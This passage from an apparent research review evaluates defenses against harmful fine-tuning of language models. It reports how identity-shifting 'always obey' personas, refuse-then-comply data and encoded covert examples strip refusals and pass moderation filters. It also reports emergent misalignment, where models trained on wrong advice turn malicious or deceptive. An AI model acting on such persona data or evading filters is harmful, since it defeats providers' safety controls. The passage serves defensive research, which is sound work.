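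**Defenses built on a harmful set.** The evidence mostly supports the survey's expectation. In the re-test by Qi, Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning on data without harmful content restored much of what RepNoise and TAR had suppressed. The mixed-data papers can't show whether the expectation holds for Booster, because their undefended models stay safe at *p* = 0.

Booster may offer partial protection because it is designed to shrink the gradient for harmful answers, which should also weaken the effect of benign training on those answers, at least for the first few steps. Testing Booster on Alpaca, at a learning rate that damages the undefended model, would show whether it does.

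As expected, moderation tools fail on purely benign data. Guan and colleagues ran their outliers through the Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool, and both rated them far less harmful than an ordinary harmful dataset. Filters also wrongly remove some harmless examples, even when there are no harmful ones to catch.

A filter that judges an example by its effect on the model, as GradShield does, has a better chance of catching risky benign examples. He et al. showed this indirectly with GSM8K. When they trained on the 100 problems that their method ranked as least risky, 19.4% of answers got the worst grade, compared with 41.0% for random problems. Math accuracy was 19.2% instead of 21.0%. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a provider could drop some risky benign examples with little loss of task accuracy.

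Lowering the learning rate is the simplest way to limit how far fine-tuning moves a model's weights, and it reduced the damage in experiments by Qi and colleagues and by Guan and colleagues. More elaborate limits have a mixed record. According to the survey, Freeze locked the weights that seemed most important for safety, but fine-tuning on Alpaca still caused damage. Its developers suspect that fine-tuning got around the frozen weights by another route.

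Some defenses limit only the first words of the answer, where refusals usually begin. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes NOICE, an attack that gets around these defenses. NOICE's training examples pair harmless requests with answers that first refuse and then comply, so the opening words stay the same.

Guan and colleagues tried several ways of dividing Lisa's training steps between safety data and outliers, and none easily removed the damage. Lisa should have done better, since it limits how far the weights move and repeats safety training. The safety data may have been partly responsible, because many safe answers in the original BeaverTails are neutral replies instead of refusals and do little to reinforce refusal.

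**Added safety examples.** These have the best results so far, though the benefit depends on the benign data. Hsiung and colleagues tested SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign on their 7B model. BackdoorAlign adds safety examples that contain a secret phrase, and the provider then inserts the phrase into the prompt when the model is in use. These are the harmful scores for the model that had trained on all 7,700 refusals:

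| Fine-tuning data | No defense | SafeInstr | BackdoorAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 32.3 | 21.7 | 3.7 |
| Dialogue summaries | 29.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 benign list examples | 69.7 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| 100 harmful examples (PureBad) | 64.0 | 44.3 | 27.3 |

With ordinary benign data, BackdoorAlign brought the score back to about where it was before fine-tuning. Both defenses did much worse on the list examples, where they had only about 10 safety examples (10% of a set of 100), compared with hundreds for the larger tasks. The small number of safety examples can't explain why the lists were harder to defend against than PureBad, which had the same proportion of them. A benign file can therefore be a harder test than a harmful one of the same size.

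Adding more safety examples doesn't always help. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original 5.5%. In Guan and colleagues' tests, as few as five safety examples reduced the damage from outliers. Adding more examples from SafeInstr, most of which are clear refusals, helped further, but adding more from BeaverTails sometimes made the model slightly more harmful.

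### Reading a result at *p* = 0

A low harmful score at *p* = 0 is evidence that a defense works only if the undefended model becomes more harmful when trained on the same data. In the Booster test on SST2, Booster has the highest harmful score of the five methods at *p* = 0 and the lowest at every other ratio, so a test without harmful data would have misleadingly ranked it last. If the undefended model becomes more harmful, as with Alpaca, a low score shows that the defense can protect a customer who has a similar task and uses the same training settings.

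Testing with purely benign data doesn't show that a defense can handle harmful examples. With SafeInstr, Hsiung and colleagues' model scored 2.7 after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries but 44.3 after PureBad (higher is less safe). Success with harmful examples doesn't guarantee safety at *p* = 0 either, especially if the benign part of the mixture was SST2, which hardly weakens the model on its own.

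The *p* = 0 run is also a useful control for mixed-data tests. Suppose an undefended model scores 35 after training on Alpaca with 10% harmful examples and 32 after training on Alpaca alone. The harmful examples may then have added very little, and a defense that lowers the score from 35 to 25 might be protecting mainly against the effects of Alpaca. With SST2, nearly all of the 33.7 comes from the harmful examples. Tests that use open-ended benign tasks therefore need this run to show whether a defense protects against the harmful examples or the benign data.

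Whether a dataset has *p* = 0 depends on who decides what is harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* also describes covert malicious fine-tuning, in which the attacker encodes harmful questions and answers so that each example looks innocent. A moderation tool might report a ratio of 0 for such a file, although the attacker would put it much higher. The survey counts training on insecure code as a benign-data attack because the code passes moderation, but few customers would call it benign. A paper that reports results at *p* = 0 should say whether its examples are ordinary task data, ordinary data selected for its effect, or data written to get past a filter.

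## Testing with data that change the model's identity

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals by giving it a new persona. Identity-shifting data contain no harmful requests or answers, but they train the model to present itself as an agent that always obeys.

Qi and colleagues introduced this attack in 2023 with ten handwritten examples. Each begins with a system prompt that gives the model a new name and tells it to obey the user absolutely. The model then either confirms its new identity or announces its obedience in a fixed opening and carries out a harmless request, such as writing something funny.

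They trained two models on the ten examples and tested them with HEx-PHI, adding the same system prompt and addressing each model by its new name. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst grade, followed by the average grade on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Before | 3 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 (1.00) | 7.3 (1.32) | 49.1 (3.08) | 87.3 (4.67) |
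| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0 (1.02) | 54.2 (3.84) | 72.1 (4.27) | 68.2 (4.15) |

The system prompt alone can't explain these results, because the original models received it too and never got the worst grade. For Llama, the ten identity-shifting examples did more damage than ten explicitly harmful ones, which raised the share of worst-grade answers to 50.0% after five passes with the same settings. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, five passes over ten harmful examples raised the share to 88.8%, and the identity-shifting data came close to that only after ten passes.

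### Why the usual test doesn't cover this attack

Like purely benign data, these data contain no harmful content for a filter to detect. None of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried flagged any of the ten examples. Their GPT-4 grader didn't either, although it had flagged all of their explicitly harmful examples.

Defenses such as RepNoise and Booster prepare a model for fine-tuning on harmful answers, but identity-changing data contain no such answers. The preparation helps only if training a model to be obedient changes it in ways similar to training it on harmful answers.

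The harmful ratio doesn't mean much here either, since it would be 0 if judged by the examples' content and 1 if judged by their purpose. Researchers usually train on identity-shifting examples alone, so the number of examples and training passes describes the attack better. A mixed test would be easy to build, for instance with 10 identity-shifting examples and 990 from Alpaca, and it would show whether the attack still works in a file that looks like a real customer's.

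Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples with the ten identity-shifting examples. After ten passes over the data, adding three safety examples lowered the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with the worst grade from 87.3% to 43.3%, and adding ten lowered it to 13.0%. When they mixed 100 explicitly harmful examples with 100 safety examples, the share was 23.0%. Safety examples therefore seem to work at least as well against identity-shifting data as against explicitly harmful data, although 13.0% is still far above the original model's 0%.

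### What the two attacks change inside the model

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, compared how the two attacks work in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They trained one copy on ten harmful AdvBench instructions with harmful answers and another on the ten identity-shifting examples. Both copies reached an average grade of about 4.5 on HEx-PHI, so differences in their internal workings can't simply reflect one attack being stronger. Testing without the system prompts used in training hardly changed the grades, which suggests that the damage doesn't depend on repeating them.

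The researchers divided a refusal into three steps: recognizing that a request is harmful, starting the answer with a refusal, and finishing the answer without harmful content.

To study recognition, they took the average difference between the original model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests at each of its 32 layers, then checked whether this difference still separated the two kinds of request in the attacked models. In the original model, it separated them well from about layer 14 onward. In the model trained on harmful examples, it still worked in the middle layers but was much less accurate after layer 19. In the identity-shifted model, the results were almost the same as in the original, so this model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones even though it answers the harmful ones.

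Leong and colleagues measured how much each part of the network raised or lowered the probability of typical first words of an answer. Both attacks strongly favored words that begin a compliant answer, mainly through the last layer and the attention components after layer 23. (Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the MLP, the other main component of each layer, processes each position separately.) Explicitly harmful data also lowered the scores of refusal words such as "Sorry" through the MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23. Identity shifting had little effect on those MLPs, and on average it lowered the scores of refusal words only about half as much.

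Finally, the researchers began each model's answer with part of a refusal and let the model continue. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, both models gave unsafe answers about half as often as they did without one. The identity-shifted model generally did worse, so a defense that protects only the first words of an answer would probably do little against it.

Both attacks act mainly on the upper layers, so protecting the lower ones doesn't directly address either. Protecting the MLPs in layers 18 to 23 might preserve the signal that a request is harmful, but identity shifting leaves that signal intact and bypasses it. The layer-freezing defense of Lee and colleagues locks the first 18 layers of a newer Llama model. If that model resembles Llama-2, fine-tuning can still change most of the parts that identity shifting affects. However, all of this evidence comes from one model and ten examples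 per attack. Fine-tuning may also get around locked layers, as it seems to have done with Freeze.

Leong and colleagues suggest using the intact signal in layers 14 to 16 to detect harmful requests while the model is in use. This should work after either attack, as long as the provider runs the model and can block its answers.

### Defenses tested on both kinds of data

The percentages in this table are harmful answers after fine-tuning, without and then with the defense.

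| Defense | Model | Explicitly harmful data | Identity-shifting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | Llama-3-8B | 70.0 → 3.3 | 53.3 → 1.2 |
| SafetyLock | Llama-3-70B | 45.8 → 3.6 | 15.6 → 5.6 |
| SafetyLock | Mistral-Large-2 | 85.5 → 1.5 | 92.1 → 0 |
| LoX | Llama-2-7B | 63 → 9 | 84.3 → 42.3 |
| SafeInstr | Llama-2-7B | 63 → 57 | 84.3 → 14 |

In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) present SafetyLock, a defense applied after fine-tuning that does not use the user's data. They run the original model on pairs of safe and unsafe answers and find the attention heads (the separate units within each attention component) whose activations best distinguish the two. For each of these heads, they compute the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe answers. SafetyLock adds this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations whenever the model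 writes an answer. The search takes a few minutes for each original model, and applying the result to a fine-tuned version takes less than a hundredth of a second.

The results are about equally good for both kinds of data, as one might expect, since the repair doesn't depend on the data. They also fit Leong and colleagues' warning that the upper layers of an attacked model tend to override corrections made in lower layers. The most effective head in Llama-3-8B is in layer 31, near the end of the network, where little can override it.

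The share of worst-graded answers makes the repair look somewhat more complete than it was. On Mistral-Large-2 with SafetyLock, only 1.5% of answers got the worst grade after training on harmful data, but the average grade was still 2.28 out of 5, so many answers must have been partly harmful. After training on identity-shifting data instead, the average was 1.38.

*LoX* (Perin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's weights before and after safety training, finds the few directions in which they changed most, and pushes the weights further in those directions before fine-tuning on the user's data. LoX easily beats SafeInstr on PureBad, but SafeInstr does much better on identity-shifting data, so choosing between them based on one dataset would give the wrong defense for the other.

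SafeInstr had proportionally more safety data in the identity-shifting test (one safety example for every ten others) than in the PureBad test (three for every 100). But this probably isn't the main reason for the difference. In Hsiung and colleagues' test, safety examples made up 10% of the set, and SafeInstr still left most of the damage from PureBad. LoX's weakness may instead come from its method, which exaggerates the effects of safety training. Leong and colleagues found that identity shifting moves a model's representations at right angles to the direction that marks harmfulness, so exaggerating those effects may not oppose it. That explanation is a guess, since the two papers used different safety-trained models.

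In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) use security vectors, which are temporary extra weights that make the model answer harmfully. The provider switches them on while fine-tuning the model's own weights on the user's data, then removes them. Because the model already fits the harmful examples when the security vectors are on, training on those examples changes its own weights very little.

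Zhou and colleagues trained the extra weights on 100 harmful examples from Anthropic's red-teaming data. They report that these weights protected Llama-2-7B-Chat against fine-tuning on up to 1,000 other harmful examples and also on the ten identity-shifting ones. The second result is more surprising, since the weights had been trained only on explicitly harmful examples. Presumably they made the model generally compliant, so it had less to learn from examples of obedience.

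BackdoorAlign, which ties safe behavior to a secret phrase, also remained effective against a persona attack, according to its own paper, *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024).

These defenses all use something besides the content of the user's examples, such as the original model's activations or added safety data. However, each group tested its own defense, and nearly all of them used the same ten examples or close variants, so a defense that worked in these tests may not work against a different obedient persona.

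### Wrong answers that change a model's character

A model's character can also change without any instruction to adopt a new one. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. It praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although the data contained neither. They called this effect emergent misalignment.

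*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder for a filter to detect, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

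Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responds to speech by morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many personas during its initial training on text. A malicious persona makes bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that persona, including its other traits.

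Emergent misalignment involves more than a loss of refusals. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree. The usual harmful score can miss this misalignment because it measures answers to harmful requests, whereas tests for emergent misalignment mostly use ordinary questions and check for malicious answers.

### How much wrong data it takes

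Wrong answers have a natural counterpart in correct ones, so a mixing ratio makes sense for them, unlike for identity-shifting data. Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in a file of 6,000. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed bad data with harmless data of the same or a different form. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added wrong medical advice to ordinary instructions.

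| Model and bad data | Mixed with | Test questions | Share at which an effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Ordinary | 25% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | Secure code | Ordinary | 75% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | Helpful chat | Ordinary | Almost no effect even at 90% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | Helpful chat | Ordinary, with the answer formatted as a Python string | 5% |
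| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes without fish | Ordinary | No effect even at 30% |
| GPT-4o, poisonous fish recipes | Safe recipes without fish | About the sea or fishing | 20% or less |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong medical advice | Alpaca | Honesty under pressure | 1% |

Benign data can hide misalignment without removing it. After training on files with up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a Python template, 22.3% of answers were misaligned after training with 20% insecure code, and 25.0% after training with 90%. The recipe models behaved similarly. After training with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing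 trip.

Chat data may have hidden the problem so well because its format differs from that of code. A model can fit both kinds of data by behaving badly around code and well in conversation. It can't separate insecure code from secure code as easily, and Wang and colleagues did see misalignment on ordinary questions at 75% when the two were mixed.

Internal measurements showed that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the code or health answers in the training data were wrong, while behavioral tests still showed no misalignment. Someone who tested only the model's answers would have concluded that a training file with 5% or 10% bad advice was safe.

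The 1% result measures a milder problem. Hu, Wang and colleagues tested whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true when a situation rewards lying. With 1% wrong medical advice in the fine-tuning data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 8%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty at shares of 1% to 5%, with weaker effects at the lower shares.

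A second test, which compares a model's reasoning with its final answer, gave less consistent results for Llama:

| Share of wrong medical advice | Deceptive answers, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Deceptive answers, Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9 | 21.7 |
| 0% | 25.7 | 18.9 |
| 2% | Not reported | 22.8 |
| 5% | 21.1 | 25.0 |
| 10% | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 23.5 | 26.3 |
| 30% | 30.6 | Not reported |
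| 50% | 26.7 | Not reported |

Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% wrong advice before it becomes clearly more deceptive. But its deception rate at 50% falls back almost exactly to the original model's, so the 30% figure could be due to chance. Qwen's rate rises steadily, which is better evidence of an effect at low shares. The percentages also may not be harmful ratios in the usual sense, because the paper defines them relative to the ordinary data. In that case, 50% would mean that a third of the whole file was wrong advice.

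In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), adding ordinary chat to bad financial, medical or sports advice sometimes reduced misalignment slightly but didn't eliminate it. The subject of the advice affected misalignment far more than adding chat did.

### Defenses against emergent misalignment

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests several fine-tuning-stage defenses, two of which had been used against harmful fine-tuning. One is LDIFS, and the other adds safe examples to the user's file, as SafeInstr does, except that most of the examples here answer harmless questions.

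They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 bad answers in one of four areas and then asked it general questions. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 |
| LDIFS | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9 | 16.5 | 9.8 | 17.9 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 5% random safe examples | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
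| 5% selected safe examples | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Persona vector | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

LDIFS had almost no effect here, although it held up well in Ham and colleagues' mixed-data test. In that test it also limited what the model learned, but here the model learned to write insecure code as well as it did with no defense. The LDIFS setting used here may have been too weak.

The KL penalty discourages the model from departing from the original model's word probabilities. It worked well but prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. Accuracy on that task was 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% to 1% with the penalty. A customer with an unusual task might therefore get no benefit from fine-tuning.

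Persona vectors and inoculation prompts work much like security vectors. They add the bad trait during training, to the model's activations or through a system prompt, which reduces the pressure on the weights to acquire it. The persona vector worked best on two of the four datasets. But in a reinforcement learning test on GSM8K, ordinary training raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, while training with the vector at the same strength lowered it to 38%.

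The selected safe examples offered the best compromise. Kaczér and colleagues chose answers to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than misaligned models do, and removed refusals because these led to more incoherent answers. To imitate an unfamiliar attack, they made this selection without misaligned models trained on the dataset they were defending against. Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences between the best defenses mean little.

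These defenses limit the spread of bad behavior more than the behavior itself. With selected safe examples, the model still gave misaligned answers to about 52% of medical questions like those in its training data, the same as without a defense. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they want customers to be able to train narrow behavior that is undesirable but relatively harmless. A provider may not count it as a success if a customer has uploaded wrong medical advice by accident.

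According to Dubiński and colleagues, adding safe examples and using inoculation prompts can also hide misalignment until a prompt contains cues from the training data. Later safety training has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues almost completely removed GPT-4o's misalignment on general questions with 35 weight updates on correct answers. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after training on 10,000 helpful conversations when their questions contained cues related to code. The low scores in the table could therefore rise if the test questions looked more like the training data. Testing the defended models on general questions with a legal, medical or coding theme would show how much of the misalignment the defenses had removed.

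## Assembling the tests and reading the results

A defense can do well against one kind of fine-tuning data and badly against another, so testing it properly takes a set of runs. Two benchmarks provide ready-made sets. SafeTuneBed simulates fine-tuning by customers of a fine-tuning service, while TamperBench, which was developed from it, searches for the most damaging attack on a model with public weights.

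### SafeTuneBed

Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on seven tasks: SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K, dialogue summaries, database queries, Alpaca and Dolly. They ran each task with 0%, 5% and 30% BeaverTails data and compared plain LoRA fine-tuning with Vaccine and Lisa, averaging over three seeds. They then gave the models AdvBench instructions and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

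Lisa went from worst to best as the harmful share rose. On benign data, attack success ranged from 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine, depending on the task, but reached 39% for Lisa. On Alpaca with 30% harmful data, it was 18.6% for Lisa and 38.5% for each of the others. Lisa also had the lowest harmfulness score on that mixture, as graded by GPT-4o-mini on a scale of 1 to 5, with 2.01 compared with 3.28 for Vaccine and 3.53 for plain LoRA. A provider whose customers mostly upload clean files might therefore be better off without Lisa, which a test at 30% alone would not show.

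One of the Vaccine figures is probably wrong. With 30% harmful data, the paper puts Vaccine's attack success rate between 41% and 58%, but reports 38.5% for Alpaca. That figure is also identical to plain LoRA's, so it may have been copied by mistake. If the true value is higher, Lisa's lead on Alpaca is even larger.

It isn't clear why Lisa does badly on benign data. Part of the reason may be that BeaverTails' safe answers include neutral replies. These could make Meta's chat model refuse less often, and the scoring method would count any neutral reply as a successful attack.

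The list of refusal phrases includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!", so an answer that opens with "Hello!" and then complies counts as a refusal. In one printed example, a model asked for a password-cracking program calls the request illegal and then gives some related code. GPT-4o-mini graded this answer 3, but it would count as a refusal under the phrase list.

The same harmful share also means very different attacks on different tasks, because Hossain and colleagues took the training settings for each task from earlier papers. This table works out what 30% amounts to, assuming that the harmful examples count toward the stated file size:

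| Task | File size | Harmful examples | Weight updates | Harmful examples processed, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, AGNEWS | 5,000 | 1,500 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| GSM8K | 5,000 | 1,500 | 50,000 | 75,000 |
| Summaries, database queries | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Alpaca | 50,098 | about 15,000 | 783 | about 15,000 |
| Dolly | 14,624 | about 4,400 | 457 | about 4,400 |

Differences between tasks in SafeTuneBed could therefore come from the length of the run as easily as from the task. On Alpaca, Lisa's settings call for 675 steps on the user's data and 75 on safety data, so its run of 783 updates has room for only one full alternation. Comparing methods on the same task is safer.

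### TamperBench

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much stronger attacker, who has the model's weights and can try many training settings. It tests 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine attacks. Two attacks train on harmless text, six train on harmful data, and one manipulates the model's internal representations without changing its weights.

For each model and each of the eight training attacks, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The researchers discarded every result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, by more than 10% of its original value. From the rest, they kept the most harmful result as measured by StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT scores answers from 0 to 1 based on how far they comply and how specific and convincing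 they are.

The cap on lost capability matters because a search for harmfulness alone can select a broken model. Without the cap, the worst attack on Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. A model that damaged might agree to help with a crime but give little useful help.

Even with the cap, at least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Smaller experiments on a 32-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model gave scores of 0.86 and 0.93, so their size did not protect them.

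Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' settings wherever they worked. The last column gives the average score over the malicious attacks.

| Defense | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalizes what a simulated harmful step would achieve | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
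| CRL | Groups the model's representations of harmful prompts together | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
| RSN-Tune | Confines safety training to selected neurons | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful prompts with irrelevant text | Within 0.04 of no defense* |
| TAR | Simulates whole attacks during training | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no effect on the other two |
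| T-Vaccine | Applies Vaccine's disturbance to selected layers | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, with MMLU-Pro down to 0.07–0.09 |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data to make harmful training less effective | At least 0.70 on the Llama models, with MMLU-Pro down to 0.07–0.09 |

*On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so the models defended with T-Vaccine and CTRL did no better than guessing and were still dangerous to release.

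A rebuilt defense can fail because of mistakes in the rebuilding, so the team checked for them. Its version of Booster lowered the score of an attacked Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03, so the code works at least against a mild attack. The evidence on RSN-Tune is weaker, since neither the rebuilt version nor the original code showed any benefit in the team's tests. The method itself may not have caused the drop in capability with CTRL, because ordinary training on the same data also caused it.

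**Benign fine-tuning.** The results are a little better when a customer damages the model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning on harmless text. The released CRL version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.26 after the two attacks with harmless text, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. CRL's developers could reasonably claim some protection against accidental damage, but not against malicious attacks.

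Many of these defenses were designed for milder conditions, so the team repeated the LoRA attack in a weaker form, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 steps. They tuned Booster and a simplified version of TAR against the strongest attack they could find within those limits. They then searched again for the best attack on each tuned model, which is fairer than reusing the attack from the tuning.

Tuned Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored 0.82 or higher, whether tuned or not.

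The weak attack had both a smaller harmful share and fewer steps than the full attack, so Booster's success against it may not be due to the rarity of harmful data. With batches of 16, 64 steps process 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. The full attack can run for 1,024 steps on harmful data alone, or about 16,000 harmful examples counting repeats. Testing Booster against two more attacks, one with 2% harmful data and 1,024 steps and one with only harmful data and 64 steps, would show which change mattered.

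SafeTuneBed and TamperBench measure different things, so their results don't conflict. SafeTuneBed's results apply when a provider controls the training settings. When the weights are published, TamperBench's worst case matters more, and so far none of these defenses changes it much.

### Rankings also depend on the model

A change of data isn't the only thing that can reverse a ranking. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compared seven older defenses with their own on three newer models. Their defense adjusts each training step to limit the share of safety examples on which the model gets much worse. These are some of the harmful scores on SST2 with 50% BeaverTails data, averaged over three seeds:

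| Method | Qwen-3.5-4B | Qwen-3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After safety training only | 35.0 | 54.6 | 78.6 |
| Undefended baseline | 54.6 | 67.0 | 91.0 |
| Vaccine | 68.8 | 60.1 | 85.1 |
| Booster | 66.5 | 62.8 | 89.4 |
| Lisa | 48.9 | 61.2 | 88.7 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's defense | 34.0 | 53.9 | 77.6 |

Vaccine and Booster do worse than no defense on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but better than no defense on the larger Qwen model. On the smaller model, they also do worse than no defense at 5% harmful data, though Booster's difference there (46.4 against 42.5) is no larger than the variation between seeds.

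Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.3 as Meta released it and 78.6 after the researchers' safety training, so the training made it less safe by this measure. The safety data were BeaverTails answers labeled safe, the same kind that may have worsened Lisa's results in SafeTuneBed. An attack can't remove much safety from a model that starts at 78.6, which makes the Llama column a poor test of any defense. Vaccine and Booster also got 20 passes of safety training, compared with three for the baseline, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of their methods.

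The choice of test prompts can also reverse a result. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), TAR lowered attack success on Llama3-8B from 90.7% to 80.8% with AdvBench prompts and from 91.3% to 76.2% with HEx-PHI prompts, but raised it from 48.3% to 64.8% with BeaverTails prompts. All three differences are larger than the reported error margins.

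### A plan with 132 runs

A researcher can cover the main kinds of data with a modest grid. Each file below has 1,000 examples, apart from the identity-shifting one.

| Part of the grid | Choice | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtures | 3 benign tasks × 2 harmful sources × 3 ratios | 18 |
| Benign data only | One file for each task | 3 |
| Identity-shifting data | The ten original examples | 1 |
| Total | | 22 |

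With three random seeds and both a defended and an undefended model for each, the total is 22 × 3 × 2 = 132 fine-tuning runs.

SST2, GSM8K and Alpaca are sensible benign tasks. The harmful examples could come from BeaverTails, which the defender may use, and LAT-Harmful, which the defender must not see before the final test. In a file of 1,000 examples, ratios of 1%, 10% and 30% give 10, 100 and 300 harmful examples, which covers cases from a few that slipped past a filter to a deliberate attack. Because the ratio and the count rise together, adding a larger file with the same number of harmful examples as one of these would help to separate their effects.

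Existing papers cover parts of this grid. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, tests a new defense on BeaverTails data at several harmful ratios, including zero. Papers more often leave out the second harmful source and the identity-shifting data.

Training should use the same number of passes and the same batch size for all three benign tasks, so that every file of 1,000 examples gets the same number of updates. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* similarly recommends changing only one variable at a time.

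The researcher should fine-tune the undefended model on all 22 files with a single seed before running the whole grid. If the model's harmful score barely rises on Alpaca alone, the learning rate is probably too low for the benign runs to test anything. If the score reaches 95 with ten LAT-Harmful examples, the two larger LAT-Harmful files won't show how the score rises with more examples, and smaller counts would be more useful. Changing the settings now doesn't favor the defense, because no defended model has run yet. The defense's own settings should come from a separate tuning attack, which requires runs beyond those in the grid.

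Tests should vary the random seed for the defense as well as the attack. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which studies how defenses erode as fine-tuning continues, all the defended models share one training seed, so an unusually good or bad seed would affect every result for that defense. Training an alignment-stage defense three times and attacking each version once takes no more fine-tuning runs than attacking a single version three times.

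Saving the model partway through each run adds little overhead and shows when a defense fails. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure safety and capability every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up equally harmful. A fine-tuning service that limits the length of a run could choose its defense based on this difference.

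The SafeTuneBed experiment took about 200 hours on one GPU. It had 189 runs (seven tasks, three ratios, three methods and three seeds), so each run and its evaluation took roughly an hour. At that rate, the grid would take about 140 hours, not counting time spent training and tuning the defense. Each older defense added for comparison would require another 66 runs, but all the defenses can be compared against the same undefended runs.

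### What to cut first

The easiest way to reduce the number of runs is to drop the third benign task, GSM8K. This cuts the grid from 132 runs to 90, though the researcher then needs another way to check that the defended model can still learn. Dropping one of the ratios as well cuts it to 66. A researcher interested in careless customers can drop the 30% ratio, and one interested in deliberate attacks can drop the 1% ratio.

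Below that, it's better to abandon the full grid and vary one thing at a time around a central file. Suppose the center is Alpaca with 10% BeaverTails data. Five other files then change one aspect each:

- LAT-Harmful instead of BeaverTails
- 30% harmful data instead of 10%
- no harmful data
- SST2 instead of Alpaca
- the identity-shifting examples.

Six files, three seeds and two models make 36 runs. This design misses failures that occur only when conditions combine, such as when the harmful data are both unfamiliar and plentiful, but it includes every kind of data at least once.

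Dropping the unfamiliar harmful source would save 54 of the 132 runs and would probably make the defense look better. But the tests would then not show whether the defense works against unfamiliar harmful data, which is the most important doubt about most alignment-stage defenses.

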